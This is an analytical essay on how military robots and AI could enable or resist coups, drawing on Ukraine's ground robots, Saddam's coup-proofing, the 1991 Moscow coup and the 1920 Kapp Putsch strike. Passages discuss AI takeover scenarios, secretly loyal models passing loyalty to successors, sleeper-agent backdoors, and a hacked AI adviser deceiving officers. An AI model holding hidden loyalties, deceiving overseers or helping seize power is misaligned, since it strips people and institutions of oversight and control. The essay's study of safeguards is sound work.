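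The NC13 unit uses ground robots only for attack and defence. Its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, describes its work in an interview, Tucha (2026), *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*. His soldiers defended one position for 45 days using just one robot, which carried a machine gun. In another operation, they used robots to capture Russian soldiers and retake territory.

Robot attacks can also fail. In autumn 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian positions near Lyman, according to Russian sources cited in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that no soldiers went with them and that Russian drones defeated the attack.

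Most of these numbers come from the ministry or the units. Units earn points for each mission they log and can spend them on equipment, so some of the growth may come from more careful logging. NC13 also says its robots have saved 6,000 lives, but Zinkevych explains that this is the number of soldiers the robots replaced on missions. Many of those soldiers would have survived the missions.

### Who steers and who chooses the target

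A machine can do one step of an attack by itself but still need a person for the next. The table shows four degrees of autonomy.

| Degree of autonomy | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Moves and fires on command | Steer, choose the target and fire |
| Partial autonomy | Drives a known route or follows a chosen target | Choose the route or target and watch for danger |
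| Supervised autonomy | Finds targets and prepares to attack them | Approve each attack or call it off |
| Full autonomy | Finds, chooses and attacks targets | Load, launch and repair the machine |

Most machines in use today belong in the first two rows. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, writes that today's "AI-enabled" drones are largely operated by pilots. One Ukrainian ground robot recently drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, but soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser, and the crew still watched for mines and Russian drones (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*).

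Activists say that armies have used drones that can strike targets independently, but only in a few cases, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Armies keep people in charge of choosing targets partly because software makes mistakes. It can recognise a tank in an open field, but it is less reliable at telling a soldier who is surrendering from one who is about to shoot. A commander who did not care about these mistakes could let the software choose targets today. It would be harder to do without the people in the last row. Steckler points out that someone has to switch on a small drone by hand before it flies, and that crews load larger ones onto catapults.

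### How many people each machine needs

Zinkevych says that destroying a dugout would take up to eight soldiers, and that his unit, NC13, sends two explosive-carrying robots instead. This might take roughly six people, or three per robot: two pilots, someone to fly a drone overhead and guide both robots, two technicians to prepare the machines and a driver to bring them forward. That is only slightly fewer people, but none of them has to go near the dugout, and they may be able to attack another one the same day.

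Holding a position takes more people per robot. Someone had to be available to control the NC13 machine gun around the clock for 45 days. That would take three operators working eight-hour shifts with no days off. With two technicians, five people would be looking after one gun, and five soldiers might have been able to hold the position themselves.

Armies can free up more people by grouping robots together. Two people could oversee the engagements of an anti-tank platoon's worth of robots, according to War on the Rocks' *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces*. A platoon usually has a few dozen soldiers, but the article argues that the rest of the platoon would move to support jobs, so the army would not shrink. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series* likewise concludes that an army with more robots needs more operators, technicians and planners,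 as well as batteries, spare parts and support vehicles.

It also needs factories. Ground robots near Kupiansk now last three or four missions but used to last 12 to 15, according to *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026). If robots lasted only 3.5 missions everywhere, October's missions would have used up about 9,000 of them. Ukraine ordered about 3,100 a month from January to July, so it could not keep up October's pace for long unless robots survived longer elsewhere or it ordered many more.

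An army that runs out of robots can go back to using soldiers. Ukraine says it has destroyed so many Russian ground robots that Russia has had to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs, as Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. The claim is uncertain, because the Ukrainian General Staff's own count since 2022 is only 3,213, which is lower than the figure of over 4,000 for 2026 alone. But a ruler who had bought robots because his soldiers were unreliable could not count on those soldiers to replace the robots he lost.

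Ukraine's machines clearly fail the refusal test. If every pilot, technician and driver stopped work, nearly all robot missions would end within a day or so. Factory workers could also stop the missions, but only after the army had used up its stock of machines.

Even so, robots may make refusal less likely. Soldiers often desert because they fear being killed, and families protest when too many sons die. According to Bidochko, the General Staff used a 2024 model to estimate that systematic use of ground robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30%. Soldiers may also refuse because they see what they are being used for, as an infantryman does when ordered to shoot at a crowd. A technician who charges batteries in the morning may not know whether the robots will go to the border or the main square, and would then have no reason to refuse until it was too late.

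### What the Pentagon and the United Nations are planning

The United States is reorganising its forces around such machines. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command in September 2026 and that it would be the US military's 12th combatant command. It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

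The plan does not suggest that the Pentagon expects to do without people soon, since one of the memo's first deadlines is for instructions to the services on careers in robotics. But the plan does show how quickly a government can try to centralise control of these weapons. A new combatant command requires legislation, though according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

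International rules are developing more slowly. On 21 November 2026, countries at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to work out a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether any rules will be binding. The conference's 128 countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty.

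Even a strong treaty might not protect people from their own ruler. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers wars between states and civil wars but excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Unless countries agreed to cover those too, a ruler could accept a ban on fully autonomous weapons in war and still use them against demonstrators.

### Fighting an army and controlling a population

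Ukraine uses its robots to fight another army, but a ruler facing an uprising needs to control a population. That means searching buildings, guarding prisoners and holding streets, perhaps for years.

The robot that held a position for 45 days only had to keep Russian soldiers away, and few civilians remain close to the front line. A robot at a city checkpoint would have to let a nurse through and stop a courier for the opposition, though neither is armed. To search a block of flats, a robot has to climb stairs, open locked doors and look inside cupboards while residents argue with it or hide things. Prison guards have to bring food, break up fights and take sick prisoners to a doctor.

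Controlling a population also takes a lot of people. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual suggested 20 to 25 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants, or at least 800,000 for a country of 40 million. This is a rule of thumb, and a ruler with good surveillance and a frightened population could manage with fewer. But even if machines did three quarters of the work, he would still need 200,000 people by the manual's ratio.

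Some of the Ukrainian evidence applies to a ruler at home. Robots could supply a besieged barracks if truck drivers went on strike, and drones could watch or attack a crowd. But most of it is weak evidence about occupation, and it may not even transfer well to other wars. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that NATO forces preparing to retake territory should not automatically copy Ukrainian units organised to wear down an attacker.

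### Did mass armies give ordinary people power?

Ordinary people may owe some of their political power to the fact that armies needed them. The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* draws on a common account of how this happened and discusses whether that power will last.

1. In the Middle Ages the strongest military force was the heavily trained, armoured horseman, whom autocracies could supply more easily than democracies.
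2. Guns made large numbers of ordinary men effective in battle, so knights could no longer reliably put down a peasant revolt.
3. States came to need mass armies and expensive weapons, and the states that could get them were those whose people were willing to fight and pay.
4. Mass-produced smart weapons may let a state fight without its people's support, and robots may follow orders that soldiers would refuse.

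Some history fits this well. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, partly because denying it to men who had fought in the First World War seemed unjust.

But the timing is a problem for the second and third steps. A commenter on the essay notes that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, yet democracy had not followed. Mass armies did not always bring democracy later either. The Soviet Union had millions of conscripts for decades but held no free elections.

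Soldiers can have power without the vote, though. In March 1917 soldiers in Petrograd, the Russian capital, joined the protesters they had been sent to suppress, and the tsar abdicated three days later. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about soldiers' power to refuse orders than as an explanation of democracy, and robots directly threaten that power.

Another critic thinks the essay is wrong about which soldiers matter. The critic argues that people gain political power when the best fighters are a large class of skilled men who can organise themselves, as the heavy infantry of ancient Athens could. Young engineers may gain power if wars now depend on their skill with drones, but everyone else may lose it if wars depend on a few executives with the best AI models. Ukraine in 2026 looks more like the first case, since almost every brigade has its own ground robot unit and needs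 skilled people to run it. That could change if machines start to choose their own targets and a few people can direct thousands of them.

The longest dispute in the comments is about occupation. A critic argues that a government gets little out of a modern economy unless people accept its authority, and that robots are no better than soldiers at persuading them to. A defender of the essay replies that a state may need robots only to guard its mines, which can supply the materials for more robots. The critic answers that no number of robots could secure the mines against a truly hostile population unless the state was willing to kill or displace everyone nearby.

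Both sides think robots would help a ruler who was willing to do that, so they disagree less than they seem to. Human soldiers have sometimes obeyed such orders. In May 1944, about 32,000 Soviet security troops deported more than 180,000 Crimean Tatars in three days. That took roughly one man for every six people deported, and no current robot could do the job. A ruler who wanted to displace people but lacked willing troops would be more likely to use machines that kill.

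### How hard would it be to seize power with machines?

Steckler doubts that anyone will soon be able to take over a country this way. He is arguing against the idea that rogue AI systems could overthrow governments by military force. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that governments and militaries may come to depend fully on AI systems, which would allow those systems to seize hard power.

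Steckler says an AI would have to take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade armed forces not to fight back. Taking over existing weapons is difficult because most are physically secured, disconnected from the internet and operated by people. The US military has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Steckler's company had about $400 million of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and he says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they controlled the whole internet and power grid.

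Steckler also argues that armies change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the US nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. The Pentagon committed only about $115 million to ground robots in 2026, out of a budget of roughly $1 trillion. He accepts that any single obstacle could be overcome, but thinks it unlikely that all of them will be.

The best reply is that armies can change quickly in a war. In June 1940 the US Army had no armoured divisions, and about three years later it had 16. Ukraine quadrupled its monthly robot missions in nine months. A long war could also remove several of Steckler's obstacles together. If four obstacles each had a 50% chance of being removed, the chance that all four would be removed is about 6% if they were independent, but could be close to 50% if the same war would remove them all.

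A human ruler would also face fewer obstacles than a rogue AI. He already commands the army, so he does not have to break into its bases. He can order the machines he wants and pay people to run them. As Forethought points out, he may need to control only part of the armed forces.

Steckler's point about crews is harder to answer, because a ruler with a robot army will need people to load, launch and repair the robots until machines can do it. If he had 2,000 robots and each needed three people, as in the dugout example, he would depend on 6,000 people. That is far fewer than in most national armies, but they could still stop the robots from operating if they all refused to work.

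## A small loyal force: Iraq's Republican Guard and the idea of an automated one

A ruler who distrusts most of his army may be able to rely on a small part of it. Many rulers keep a loyal core of well-armed troops near the capital, partly to stop other units from seizing power. Saddam Hussein, president of Iraq from 1979 to 2003, had one of the largest such forces. He constantly struggled to find enough people he could trust, a problem that machines might one day solve for other rulers.

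### How Saddam Hussein protected himself from his army

Coup-proofing means arranging armed forces and security services so that no part of them can easily overthrow the ruler. Arab rulers had good reason to try it, because plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded, according to *Coup-Proofing* (1999). Its author, James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied how Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia made coups much rarer.

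Saddam gave relatives and people from his home town, Tikrit, the posts from which someone could launch a coup. But he did not have enough relatives to fill an army. His tribe had about 22,000 people, or 0.1% of the population, and only about 3,000 of them would have been men aged 20 to 39. Quinlivan calculates that a community needs more than 70,000 people to raise a division of 10,000 soldiers, even if every man of that age joins.

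Saddam's parallel army, the Republican Guard, therefore had to take in outsiders as it grew. In 1980 it was a single large brigade, which the regime could fill mostly with trusted men. Then Iraq came close to losing its war with Iran, and the Guard expanded to seven brigades by 1986 and later to 28. It recruited from many communities and drafted college students. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam created a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the ordinary one. By the late 1990s his ground forces looked like this:

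| Force | Size |
|---|---|
| Regular army | 18 divisions (3 armoured, 3 mechanised, 12 infantry) |
| Republican Guard | 6 divisions (2 armoured, 3 mechanised, 1 infantry) |
| Special Republican Guard | 4 brigades |
| Special forces | 2 brigades |

The Republican Guard had a quarter of Iraq's 24 divisions but nearly half of the armoured and mechanised ones. Quinlivan explains that a parallel army only has to be able to fight off disloyal units near the capital, not win a civil war.

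Saddam also had several security agencies watch the army and one another. The regime had learned the danger of relying on a single agency when its only security chief nearly seized power in June 1973. The military's own security service had about 5,000 people, enough to put agents in every formation. Many members of these agencies had taken part in the regime's crimes and expected to die if it fell. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived.

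The regime trained its regular officers well in technical skills, despite the apparent risk from the loyalty–competence trade-off. Quinlivan argues that skilled officers can better judge how many units they would need to defeat the guard. To recruit those units, they would have to let more people into the plot, and each new person makes discovery more likely.

Coup-proofing made the army worse at fighting other countries. Iraq's chief of staff said the Guard invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. Defence in Depth's *Coup proofing insurgencies and militias* (2015) explains that regimes guarding against coups cut back on exercises, because a general with ammunition for live-fire practice could use it to attack the palace. In 1973 Syria kept its newest tanks away from the divisions that began its attack on Israel, and used the tanks later in worse conditions.

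For Saddam, though, the arrangement worked. During the Gulf War, Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute noted that three Guard divisions were near Baghdad and might save the regime even if Iraq lost. After Iraq lost, regular troops around Basra joined an uprising that spread through the south. Baghdad, a city of about 4 million, stayed quiet, and loyal forces crushed the revolt. Saddam remained in power until a US-led invasion in 2003.

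### Do rival forces prevent coups?

The political scientist Erica De Bruin calls the use of rival forces counterbalancing, and her figures suggest it helps rulers survive. In *Coup-Proofing for Dummies* (2014), she reports that about 40% of coup attempts succeed on average, but only 21% do in countries with three or more overlapping security forces. The figure is 14% where ethnic or party loyalties bind those forces to the ruler.

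In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) finds that rival forces stop coups mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making it hard for plotters to coordinate. A new ruler might disband the old ruler's guard, so its members have their own jobs to defend. De Bruin looked closely at 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Matthews (2025) finds that presidential guards also make plotters less likely to capture the leader, and that coups are more likely to succeed when plotters do capture him.

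But De Bruin finds that rival forces do not make coup attempts rarer, and that creating a new one raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. If a ruler faces a 10% chance of an attempt each year, he has a 4% chance of losing power at a 40% success rate and about a 2% chance at a 21% success rate. A new force would have to raise the chance of an attempt from 10% to 19% to cancel that benefit. The rise may also have another explanation, since rulers who expect a coup are more likely to create such a force.

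A 2012 study by Jonathan Powell, described in *Coup proofing latent concept and measurement*, got different results. It found that paramilitary forces reduced both coup attempts and successes, but that the number of effective ground forces made no significant difference. The evidence that rival forces make coups fail is therefore fairly good, but it is less clear whether they provoke or deter attempts.

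A guard can also threaten the ruler it protects. In late 1983 Syria's president, Hafez al-Asad, fell ill and began to suspect that his brother Rifaat wanted his job. Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, four brigades that made up the largest force in Damascus. Asad brought units loyal to him into the city, and the two sides faced each other for about a month before Rifaat backed down. Asad kept power because he had more than one guard and could tell which side each was on.

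### Moscow, August 1991: the troops who would not go in

On 19 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the main security service, so on paper they commanded almost all the country's soldiers, police and security agents. They confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, then the largest Soviet republic, led the opposition from the Russian parliament building. Tens of thousands of people gathered outside to defend it.

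The plotters planned to storm the building two nights later, with the KGB's elite Alpha Group in a leading role. Alpha had helped to storm the Afghan president's palace in 1979 and the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania, in January 1991, but this time its officers expected a bloodbath and declined to attack. Accounts differ on how far they defied a direct order and how far commanders in several units stalled, waiting for someone else to move. The attack never took place, and the coup collapsed on 21 August.

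These troops had an extra reason to hesitate, because the men giving the orders had just detained the president. But a lawful ruler who sends soldiers against his own parliament raises similar doubts. The plotters had few other units that could have done the job. A ruler can choose a few hundred men more carefully than a whole army, but if they refuse, he may have nobody to replace them.

Refusal was less effective in October 1993, when Yeltsin, now the ruler, wanted to clear his opponents out of the same building. Alpha hesitated again, but a few army tanks shelled the building, and its defenders surrendered that day.

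### Guards from abroad

Some rulers have tried to avoid such refusals by using foreigners. When a crowd attacked the palace of Louis XVI of France in August 1792, many of the French guardsmen joined it. His Swiss Guards fought, and about 600 of them died, but they were too few to save the monarchy. The sultans of Egypt bought foreign boys as slaves and trained them as soldiers, known as Mamluks. These soldiers had no local families to side with, but in 1250 they killed the sultan and took power.

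The same reasoning applied to the foreign battalion that Erik Prince's company recruited for Abu Dhabi in 2011. The New York Times reported that the plan was for about 800 troops, including Colombians and South Africans, and that Prince did not want Muslims because he thought they might be unwilling to kill other Muslims.

### Machines loyal to one person

An automated guard could in theory avoid most of these problems. It would have no relatives in the crowd and no ambitious brother in command. It could also grow from one brigade to 28 without recruiting strangers, so the size of the ruler's tribe would not limit it. The guards De Bruin describes resist coups partly to keep their jobs, a motive robots would not need. This would take much better machines than today's, which still need crews.

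Present military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are supposed to make sure it acts lawfully. Forethought is particularly worried about the moment when machines replace those operators. Designers would then have to decide when a machine should refuse an order. Commanders may not trust software to make that decision, particularly in a constitutional crisis when each side claims the law supports it. In AXRP's August 2025 podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says it might be completely legal under current law to program US military robots simply to obey the president.

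The loyalty could also be secret. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He could tell them to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. One of these models might pass every safety test, and an army might then put it into its robots. Years later, the robots could obey the company's head instead of the army.

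Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular signal appears. In April 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought that adding a secret loyalty to a prominent model would take so much technical work that colleagues would notice. AI agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the number of people who would have to know about the change is probably falling. Auditors may get better at detecting secret loyalties, but Forethought warns that they would need access to the training data and code, and might have weaker AI than the company they were checking.

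A secret loyalty would endanger the ruler as well as his opponents. Asad had time to bring in other troops against his brother, but a ruler whose robots secretly obeyed someone else might learn of it only when they turned on him. He could buy from two suppliers and have one set of robots guard against the other, as Saddam did with his two guards. Two suppliers would help only if they were really independent, and dividing the force this way might bring back the coordination problems that weakened Iraq's army.

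### How much of an army would have to be automated?

A coup seldom requires the support of most of the army. In *Seizing Power*, Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, and concluded that a coup is a coordination game. Soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters therefore seize radio stations to convince the military that almost everyone in it supports them, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains. If nobody contradicts the broadcast, soldiers may join the coup because they expect the others to, which would make the claim true.

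For example, suppose a commander gains 10 if he resists a coup and it fails, loses 40 if he resists and it succeeds, and gets 0 if he stays in his barracks. He will resist only if he thinks the coup has less than a 20% chance of success. Many commanders who dislike the plotters will therefore wait. In Bolivia in 2024, General Juan José Zúñiga sent troops to the presidential palace, but other senior officers did not support him and the coup attempt quickly failed, according to the Journal of Democracy.

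Now suppose that a president wants to shut down parliament by force. The army has 100 human battalions, 20 of which could reach the capital within a day, and he also has some automated battalions there. To keep the example simple, assume that:

- every automated battalion obeys him and fights as well as a human one;
- human battalions either resist him or stay in their barracks;
- he succeeds if his automated battalions outnumber the human ones that resist and arrive in time.

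The table shows the share of the total force, human and automated, that he would need to automate, with the number of automated battalions in brackets.

| Human battalions that resist | Only the 20 nearby can arrive in time | All 100 can arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% (3) | 10% (11) |
| 50% | 10% (11) | 34% (51) |
| 100% | 17% (21) | 50% (101) |

The answer ranges from 3% to 50%, depending on what the human commanders do and how quickly they can arrive. If an automated battalion were worth only half a human one, the range would be 5% to 67%. Distance matters here, which fits Capozza's argument in *When Coups Win* that arms, command and proximity decide coups, and that numbers alone add nothing.

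The president can also influence how many battalions resist. Commanders who know that his machines will carry out orders without delay may rate his chances higher and be more likely to stay in their barracks. In Moscow, by contrast, the plotters lost momentum partly because their own troops visibly wavered. But if the machines broke down or opponents jammed their signals on camera, commanders might quickly decide that the president would lose.

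AI could also change what commanders believe about one another. Forethought describes a scenario in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser and plotters hack it. The adviser then tells all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. This would require no military robots, and it might be more convincing than a radio broadcast because each officer would think he was getting a private assessment.

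In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that 10% of an automated force could be enough to seize power if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Making military AI stand down whenever the legality of an order is unclear, which may seem the safest design, would leave the country to whoever controlled the robots that didn't stand down. Robots that intervened to defend the constitution could prevent this, but somebody would have to decide in advance how they should identify the side defending it.

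### One order, no one to question it

Armies normally depend on many people to turn a general order into action. A command to capture an island becomes thousands of smaller orders to steer a ship or attack a target. Officers and soldiers usually obey, but they can question an order, delay it or refuse if it is clearly unlawful. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that automation removes this protection one level at a time. A pilot in a crewed aircraft can already direct a handful of drones in place of human wingmen. Next, a lead drone could direct the others, and a person would only give it a general objective. If armies continue this way, one person could end up commanding a force that carries out every order.

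The danger grows well before that point. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through ten officers, any of whom can stop it, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The order gets through about 35% of the time. With only two officers left, it gets through 81% of the time. Torges adds that a hacker, a disloyal insider or a misaligned AI system could also exploit a chain this short, because compromising a few points of control is much easier than compromising a thousand.

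Nuclear weapons have long posed a similar problem, since a handful of people control enormous force. Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from the way nuclear states handle it:

- **Integrity of command** means that the force acts only on genuine orders, for example by checking cryptographic codes.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one point can control and avoids a weakness that all the systems share.
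- **Soundness of command** provides a check on the orders themselves. It can require several people to agree before the force acts, or have those further down refuse orders that are illegal.

A ruler has good reason to want integrity of command and containment, because they protect his control from hackers, rivals and faulty machines. Torges expects resistance to soundness of command, because it restricts the commander, who usually has to agree to it. Codes that prove an order came from the president don't stop a president who orders a coup, and could even help him by authenticating his order to every machine.

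A ruler might also accept containment only for his subordinates. He could divide the force among five commanders so that none could overthrow him, while keeping command of all five himself. Saddam's rival forces, which answered to him through separate channels, had much the same effect. To protect the public, the limit has to apply to the ruler too. Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that orders should need several senior officials, possibly with a judicial veto.

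The nuclear example is less encouraging on this point. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike. The officers who carry it out work in pairs and check that the order is authentic, but nobody has to agree that it is wise. In 1974, when President Nixon was close to resigning, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. He had no clear legal authority for this, and his precaution depended on officers being willing to call him before they obeyed.

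## Workers who strike: the defeat of the Kapp Putsch in 1920

A ruler whose soldiers obey him can occupy every ministry and still be unable to govern, because other people run the trains, power stations and banks. In March 1920 German workers and officials helped defeat a coup in four days by refusing to cooperate, even though the army would not defend the elected government.

### Four days in Berlin

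The coup grew out of a dispute about disbanding troops. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to shrink its army, and the government decided to dissolve the Freikorps, volunteer units of mostly former soldiers. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the regular troops around Berlin, refused to lose one of the strongest units, the Ehrhardt Brigade, and on the night of 12 March he sent it into the city. The defence minister asked his generals to stop it. Nearly all of them declined, on the principle that German soldiers do not shoot at German soldiers.

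President Friedrich Ebert and most of his ministers fled before dawn. According to *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (Schneider, 2021), 5,000 men then occupied the government quarter, and Wolfgang Kapp, an official from East Prussia, had himself proclaimed chancellor.

The ministers left behind a call for a general strike. In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, Brecht (1966), then a chancellery official, recalls that the government's press chief handed him the text on the way out, having added the names of the Social Democratic ministers by hand. Brecht passed it to the newspapers. He then put the chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat so that Kapp could not make his decrees look official, and told one of Kapp's men that he recognised only the constitutional chancellor.

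Kapp's daughter came to the chancellery that Saturday to draft a manifesto to the nation. According to *Gene Sharp's account of Kapp Putsch, Germany (1920)*, she found no typist or typewriter, and the text missed the Sunday papers.

The strike began in Berlin on Sunday and spread across the country on Monday, when 12 million people took part. Trains, trams, the post, telephone exchanges and newspapers stopped. Berlin's electricity, gas and water failed, according to GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents. Kapp offered the unions posts in his government. When their leader, Carl Legien, refused, Kapp threatened to have strike leaders shot, and soldiers fired on strikers in several towns. The strike kept growing. The Communists, who had at first rejected it, joined on Sunday, the Christian unions on Monday and the civil servants' federation on Tuesday, though Schneider notes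 that many of their members had already stopped work.

Kapp also ran out of money. He asked the central bank, the Reichsbank, for 10 million marks, but the request needed an authorised signature, and all the undersecretaries in the ministries had refused to sign. The cashier rejected Kapp's own signature as worthless.

On Wednesday 17 March the Berlin Security Police demanded that Kapp resign, and he did. Lüttwitz tried to carry on as a military ruler, but his officers abandoned him. As the brigade marched out the next day, it fired machine guns into a jeering crowd and killed 12 people.

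### Which refusal defeated Kapp?

Brecht attributes the putsch's defeat equally to the workers, the loyalty of most senior officials and the shallowness of the venture. He was one of those officials, so he may be generous to them. Many other officials privately sympathised with Kapp and were waiting to see who would win. In the eastern provinces a significant number went over to him, and Prussia later removed 88 district administrators for being willing to follow the coup.

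Even officials who were only waiting to see whether Kapp would last hurt him, because he needed their signatures immediately. They might well have signed a week later if he had looked secure. The strike made this much less likely, since anyone in Berlin could see that he couldn't keep the electricity on. The two refusals probably worked together, with the officials delaying Kapp over the weekend and the strike then persuading the undecided that he would fail.

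The bank's refusal depended on Kapp's restraint. His men had machine guns and could have broken into the vaults. Doing so would have destroyed his claim to be a lawful chancellor, but a more ruthless man might have accepted that.

Splits within the army hurt both sides. The army's refusal to fight the putsch drove out the elected government, but most commanders outside the east never openly committed themselves to Kapp. The strike also led conservative politicians to fear a communist revolution more than they liked the coup, and they pressed Kapp and Lüttwitz to step down.

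Coups can fail without a crippling strike. In *The Anti-Coup*, Sharp and Jenkins compare Berlin with two later cases. When French generals in Algeria rebelled in April 1961, ten million workers in France struck for only an hour. Loyal pilots hurt the coup more directly by flying two thirds of the transport planes out of Algeria, which made it hard for the rebels to reach Paris. In Moscow in 1991, most workers ignored Yeltsin's call for a general strike, but elite troops declined to attack. Berlin is better evidence for the power of workers, since the troops there remained willing to shoot.

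### Iran's oil workers and Myanmar's civil servants

In Iran a much smaller group had similar power. The shah's government got most of its income from oil, and about 37,000 workers kept the industry running. Strikes cut output from around 6 million barrels a day in September 1978 to about 1.5 million in early November. The shah appointed a military government, soldiers moved into the oilfields, and production recovered for a few weeks before the workers walked out again. In January 1979 output averaged roughly half a million barrels a day, less than Iran consumed.

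Iran had been exporting about 5 million barrels a day at around $13 each, so a complete stoppage cost some $65 million a day. The shah left on 16 January, and his last government fell on 11 February when the army declared itself neutral. Huge demonstrations and mutinies also contributed, but the oil strike deprived the government of money and fuel while the army was deciding whether to keep fighting. The November recovery shows that force can get people back to work, at least briefly.

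Mass refusal failed in Myanmar. After the army seized power on 1 February 2021, doctors and nurses began a civil disobedience movement, and teachers, railway workers and bank staff joined them. By some estimates, several hundred thousand public employees took part. By May the authorities had suspended more than 125,000 teachers. Most trains stopped, banks closed for weeks, and the economy shrank by about 18% that year, according to the World Bank.

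The generals stayed in power. They had income from natural gas, which foreign companies helped produce, and from businesses the army owned. Few soldiers defected. The army also cared less about schools and hospitals than the strikers did, so closing them put little pressure on it. Troops evicted striking railway workers from state housing, and many strikers ran out of savings. The resistance turned increasingly to armed struggle and later took large areas of the country from the army. But the generals still controlled the capital when they held elections in December 2025 without the main opposition party.

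### How long each side can last

The outcome of a strike depends partly on which side can hold out longer. Suppose a government spends $100 million a day and has $1.2 billion in reserve. It gets $60 million a day from economic activity that a general strike would stop and $40 million from other sources. During a strike it would be $60 million short each day and run out of money after 20 days, so strikers who could last 30 days would win.

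If machines did enough of the strikers' work to save half of the lost income, the shortfall would be $30 million a day and the government would last 40 days, longer than the strikers. A ruler can therefore defeat a strike without replacing every striker. Getting $70 million a day from other sources, such as oil or gas, would have the same effect without any machines.

Kapp had almost no reserves and lasted four days. The shah, who had a functioning state and plenty of foreign currency, lasted about three months after the oil strikes began. Myanmar's generals could hold out longer than most of their striking employees.

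Strikes that stop services people need every day put pressure on a ruler fastest, but they also hurt the strikers. The artist Käthe Kollwitz described the strike's effects on her working-class district of Berlin in her diary, which GHDI has published in translation. On 22 March, when some workers were still on strike to demand political changes, the district had no light or coal and its water pumps were failing. Her husband, a doctor, was desperate about what the food shortages would do to children.

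Replacements for striking workers already existed in 1920. On 17 March Kollwitz noted that western Berlin had electric light because students and schoolchildren were doing the work, while her own district was completely dark. They belonged to the Technische Nothilfe, a technical emergency corps that began with army engineers and recruited civilians to run vital services during strikes. *The Technische Nothilfe in the Weimar Republic* reports that it worked in many places during the putsch, which helped Kapp's side. The corps later kept vital services running through the rail strike of 1922 and printed banknotes during a strike at the state printing office in 1923.

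At its peak in 1924–25 the corps had 441,772 members, less than 4% of the number who had struck against Kapp. It could still be useful because it concentrated on the few jobs that did the most harm when they stopped. A ruler with robots would probably concentrate them on such jobs too.

Ordinary soldiers made poor replacements. France occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, in 1923 to obtain coal, and Rosenberg (1936), in *A History of the German Republic*, observes that cavalrymen and gunners could not become miners. Replacing half a million trained workers who knew the mines would have taken time. Germany gave up its resistance that September, largely because its currency had collapsed as the government printed money to support the strikers.

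### The strikers of 1920, trade by trade

Software already does some of the jobs held by the workers who stopped Berlin, and much of this happened before modern AI. The table shows roughly what could continue in a rich country today if the same trades went on strike.

| Trade | What stopped in 1920 | What could continue today | What would soon need people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity, gas and water | Wind and solar farms, routine control of many plants | Repairs, fuel deliveries, emergencies |
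| Rail | Trains and trams | Lines built or converted for driverless trains | Most other trains, track repairs |
| Post and telephones | Letters and calls | Calls and messages | Parcels, broken cables |
| Printing | Newspapers | Online publishing | Printed papers and banknotes |
| Banking | Kapp's payments to his troops | Electronic payments | Authorising large payments, delivering cash |
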